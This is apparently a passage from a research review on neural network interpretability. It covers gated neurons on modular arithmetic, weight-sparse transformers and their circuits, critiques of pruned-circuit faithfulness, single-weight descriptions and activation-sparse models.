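Gating can make single neurons less informative in small models trained on arithmetic. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer Transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Models solve this task by representing the numbers as waves of different frequencies. To see whether each neuron follows a single wave, Smithline and Mascioli calculated its Fourier concentration, the share of its variation that falls on its strongest frequency. A neuron that follows one wave perfectly has a concentration of 1.

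They made the same calculation for principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for the most variation in the activations. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Measurement | Ungated block | Gated block |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in single neurons | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Concentration in the strongest component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Average over the six strongest components | 0.36 | 0.46 |
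| Variation in the ten strongest components | 85.8% | 100.0% |

Both kinds of model solved the task almost perfectly. In the gated blocks, however, the clearest structure occupied only a few dimensions, each a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. Counting dependencies neuron by neuron could make such a simple computation look dense.

The results for single neurons varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.13 for ungated blocks and 0.12 for gated ones, so the gap between their averages is only about twice its standard error. A digit-by-digit addition task gave a larger difference, 0.44 against 0.07. The gated block in that comparison had about a quarter fewer parameters, but halving the number of neurons in the ungated block did not change its score, so the number of neurons probably does not explain the gap.

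In one training run, Smithline and Mascioli measured the two branches of the gated neurons separately. The gate had a concentration of 0.36 and the linear reading 0.37, not far below the 0.44 of an ungated neuron, but their product had only 0.22. Multiplying the branches therefore obscures the structure. In the masking test, a gated neuron that serves as a source passes on this product, so a later neuron that needs one frequency might have to combine many such sources.

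That could be another reason why Qwen2.5-0.5B needed a larger retained share than GPT-2. But the small models have only one layer, so no later feedforward neuron reads these outputs, and Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that their figures carry over to large language models. Feucht and colleagues found a less extreme case in Llama 3.1 8B, which is also gated. They identified 28 addition neurons, and the computation was spread over several neurons but not the whole layer.

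Image models also provide evidence against using single neurons as units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand, because AlexNet distributes its representations over many neurons. Cammarata's results with InceptionV1 suggest that architecture strongly affects this, so an old image classifier is weak evidence about current language models. But the AlexNet result does show that a nonlinearity on every neuron is not enough to make neurons the best units.

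Language models spread factual knowledge over many neurons too. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they were legible even though no small group of them was necessary. Shone and Dunlap explain this by proposing that a model recalls a fact through several paths. A later neuron that uses the fact may therefore have many legible sources, but a much shorter list of them might be sufficient because the paths partly duplicate one another.

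## Models trained to have few connections per neuron

Knittel and Pfister looked for sparse dependencies in models whose weights are nearly all nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead forced most weights to zero during training, so that their models have few connections. Ordinary models can be compared with these.

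### Forcing weights to zero

Gao and colleagues trained small models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also have mild activation sparsity, with about a quarter of activations nonzero.

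These models learn with the limit on connections in place, whereas a pruned dense model loses connections only after training. A neuron connected to only a few coordinates of the residual stream cannot easily detect a concept spread across hundreds of them, so training favours giving each concept its own coordinate. The coordinates are then no longer arbitrary, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

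As in pruned models, a neuron with few input weights can still have many sources. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines a neuron in one of these models that has nine nonzero input weights. If every earlier neuron wrote to nine of the 2,048 coordinates, chosen at random, about 4% of earlier neurons would write to at least one coordinate that this neuron reads. For a last-layer neuron in an eight-layer model with GPT-2's proportions, that would be about 2,200 neurons.

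In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the OpenAI researchers writes that weight sparsity implies sparse connections if both neurons and residual coordinates count as units. By that count, the neuron above has nine sources. If only neurons and attention dimensions count, as in Knittel and Pfister's lists, the same neuron could have thousands.

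### A circuit for closing quotation marks

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. A node is a neuron, an attention dimension, or a coordinate that a block reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a switch that either keeps its activation or replaces it with its mean. With the model's weights fixed, an optimiser sets the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. It stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

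In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it includes two neurons in the first feedforward block. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe one as active on double quotes and the other on single quotes. Together they set two coordinates of the stream:

| Opening mark | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | "Any quote" coordinate | "Which quote" coordinate |
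|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Single | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are simplified, but their signs match the circuit. Both neurons raise the first coordinate, while one raises the second and the other lowers it. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second coordinate from that position. A positive second coordinate favours a closing double quote, and a negative one favours a closing single quote.

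The two neurons and two attention channels in the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to inspect them all. The circuit uses 9 of these edges.

Other circuits were harder to isolate. One distinguishes nested lists from flat ones by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Its core has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but 283 edges connect its channels to the rest of the network. The averaging implies that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Both the full model and dense models of similar ability made these mistakes. This successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its accuracy on the original task, which the pruning had optimised for.

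### Circuits sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues also pruned a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. These smaller circuits were necessary for the task, since ablating only their nodes severely harmed performance.

The dependency hypothesis could still be true even though pruning finds larger circuits in dense models. The hypothesis is that neurons in dense models already depend on few sources, so most of their connections are weak. The researchers measure a circuit by its edges, but their pruning removes nodes rather than individual edges, so the measure counts every weak connection between the remaining nodes. If ten coordinates feed ten neurons in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges, even if only 20 have any real effect. In a sparse model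 where each neuron takes input from two of the ten coordinates, the same nodes have 20 edges.

The nodes also include residual coordinates. Arora and colleagues found a 100-fold gap between circuits of coordinates and circuits of neurons, so the choice of nodes alone could account for much of a 16-fold difference.

The comparison is good evidence that dense models lack compact circuits at the level of single weights and coordinates, but much weaker evidence about how many sources a neuron in a dense model has. Running Knittel and Pfister's masking test on both kinds of model would measure that directly, and Gao and colleagues have released the weights of their sparse models. If the sparse models needed a much smaller retained share at equal fidelity, that would show that training can produce sparser dependencies than ordinary models have.

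### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units can't skip a block that has only scattered zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, they can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Many neurons also stop activating during training, which wastes more compute. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

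Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, probably because the nonzero weights can be selected from more possible connections. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A year later, Barez and colleagues listed this limit and the compute required as obstacles. The smallest model in Knittel and Pfister's study, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters, which is beyond the range in which the method works well.

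### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models would be more useful if they helped explain dense ones, so Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and feedforward block. One half of each bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other half translates back. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

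To test the bridges, the researchers changed one coordinate in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quote and set the sparse model's "which quote" coordinate to the value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The intervention had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon.

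These two hand-picked examples in four-layer models suggest that the dense model represents the same property. However, the translated change can involve every coordinate of the dense stream, so the examples do not show how many dense neurons write this property or depend on it.

### Interpretable but unfaithful circuits

A pruned circuit can perform a task in a way that the full model does not. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer weight-sparse models on simple stories and wrote his own version of the pruning method. He mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two pronoun tasks, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent on a question-mark task. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so counting weak connections does not fully explain the sparse models' advantage.

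He then gives four reasons to doubt that the circuits show what the models really do:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for circuits that continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, which continues with "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- **Missing attention patterns.** In the full model, one head looks back from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. It still works because the remaining nodes respond almost only to names.
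- **Changed roles.** One node responds to questions in the pruned model but not in the original. Another is positive on male names in the original and negative on female names after pruning.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female name, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The full model was also right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy, but many of their circuits simply chose the opposite gender to the second name. They therefore failed on the same-gender sentences.

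Normalisation may be one cause. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. A few nodes can then have the effect that many had in the full model. Fixing the divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. This improved the circuits' behaviour on new inputs in one model but worsened it in another.

Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and he acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. A commenter on the post praised the evidence about changed roles but had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet the strictest standards of faithfulness, though they thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Drori criticizes the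 pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile.

### Whether the criticism applies to dense models

A second commenter reported similar problems in other work and suspected that recent research on neurons has them too, but had not checked. The concern is that the effects of ablated components can cancel out. Suppose six neurons add 3, 2, −2, 1, −3 and 1 to the score for the right answer, for a total of 2. Ablating all but the second neuron leaves the total at 2, so that neuron alone seems to explain the answer. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the other neurons to ablate. In this example, the adversary would ablate the three positive ones, and the total would fall to −3.

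Drori's objections largely do not apply to Knittel and Pfister's single-neuron test. The test ranks sources by a relevance score that does not depend on the model's predictions, so no search can find a combination that works by chance. The kept sources have their activations from the intact model, so their roles cannot change. The divisor also comes from the intact model.

In the whole-model test, each masked neuron passes an altered activation to later neurons, so there is a greater risk that a neuron takes on a new role while perplexity stays low. This seems unlikely to happen to many neurons, because the ranking does not optimise perplexity and the test covers ordinary text rather than a choice between two words. Comparing every neuron's activations in the masked and intact models would show whether it happens.

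Circuits for a single behaviour are at greater risk, in both dense and sparse models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six ways ablation experiments commonly differ and shows that the faithfulness scores of three published circuits are highly sensitive to them. Arora and colleagues choose neurons by their estimated effect on the verb, without searching through combinations, so they have less chance of finding an accidental solution than Gao and colleagues do. But their circuits also change the inputs to the neurons they keep, so those neurons might play a different role than in the full model, even if the circuit is highly faithful on one kind of sentence.

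### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study when a single weight matters on ordinary text, so they don't need to choose a task. They set the weight to zero and find the tokens whose predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 candidate descriptions of those tokens as short Python functions.

To test a description, they compare restoring the weight only where the description applies with restoring it everywhere else. For a description to count as good, the first repair must undo at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters on the words "import" and "from". Restoring it on those words undid all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere undid none.

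The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test requires a reliably high average score over ten more text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

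The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The order of the models is more reliable than any one percentage, because it stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, while the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

In a dense model, one neuron's influence on another is spread over hundreds of coordinates, and each weight acts on only one of them. A single weight may therefore have no describable role even if the neuron as a whole depends on very few sources, so the low figures for dense models are not evidence against sparse dependencies.

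In the study, the neuron with nine input weights responds to numbers, and separate weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights. Six of them matter on words such as "whispered" and "shouted", and three others lower its activation on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Only the strongest 20 of the 86 had measurable effects on the model's predictions, so even in a model with few connections, a neuron may rely mainly on a minority of its connections.

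The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can also miss roles that depend on more distant context. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when its description could use only the current token, and 0.83 when the description could also use the previous eight tokens.

### Limiting active neurons instead of weights

*Sparse Transformer* instead limits how many neurons are active and leaves the weights dense. Its main model has 8,192 neurons in each of five layers, and only the eight most active in each layer pass on their activations at any token.

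Limiting the number of active neurons takes far fewer extra resources than making the weights sparse. Across 35 models trained on children's stories, when the number of active neurons per layer was reduced from 64 to 8, the blocks had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction loss. The five-layer models are small, so the relationship may not hold at larger scales.

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept about 95% of that probability when all neurons except a circuit of 11 were set to zero. Removing those 11 instead reduced the probability to about a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. Some of the 11 respond to words in the prompt, others respond to hunger or to named characters, and the rest make the verb more likely.

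The study repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, it found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard. These circuits had a median of 12 neurons and ranged from 3 to 49. Some were sufficient but not necessary. For example, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left the word with 90% of its original probability.

Such small circuits are less surprising in this model than in a dense one. If each of the ten words in the first prompt is one token, at most 400 neuron activations are nonzero across the whole prompt, so most of the model's 40,960 neurons are already inactive. The search selects neurons for their effect on the chosen word, so Drori's criticism could apply to it. The search also does not show how many sources each neuron has.

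In a second experiment, which is more relevant to dense models, the researchers trained an ordinary feedforward block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks with 8,192. Each dense neuron came to mix many sparse ones, with about 150 of them accounting for 80% of its association with the sparse block. Conversely, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of each sparse neuron's association with the dense block.

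Superposition of this kind need not make dependencies very broad. A later neuron that depends on the signal of one original neuron could get most of it from about 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons (2%). One that depends on five unrelated signals might use 100 (about 10%), which is close to the retained shares that worked in GPT-2. These estimates are rough because the associations come from average activations rather than ablations, and because a later neuron might need other sources to cancel the unrelated signals that the same dense neurons carry.
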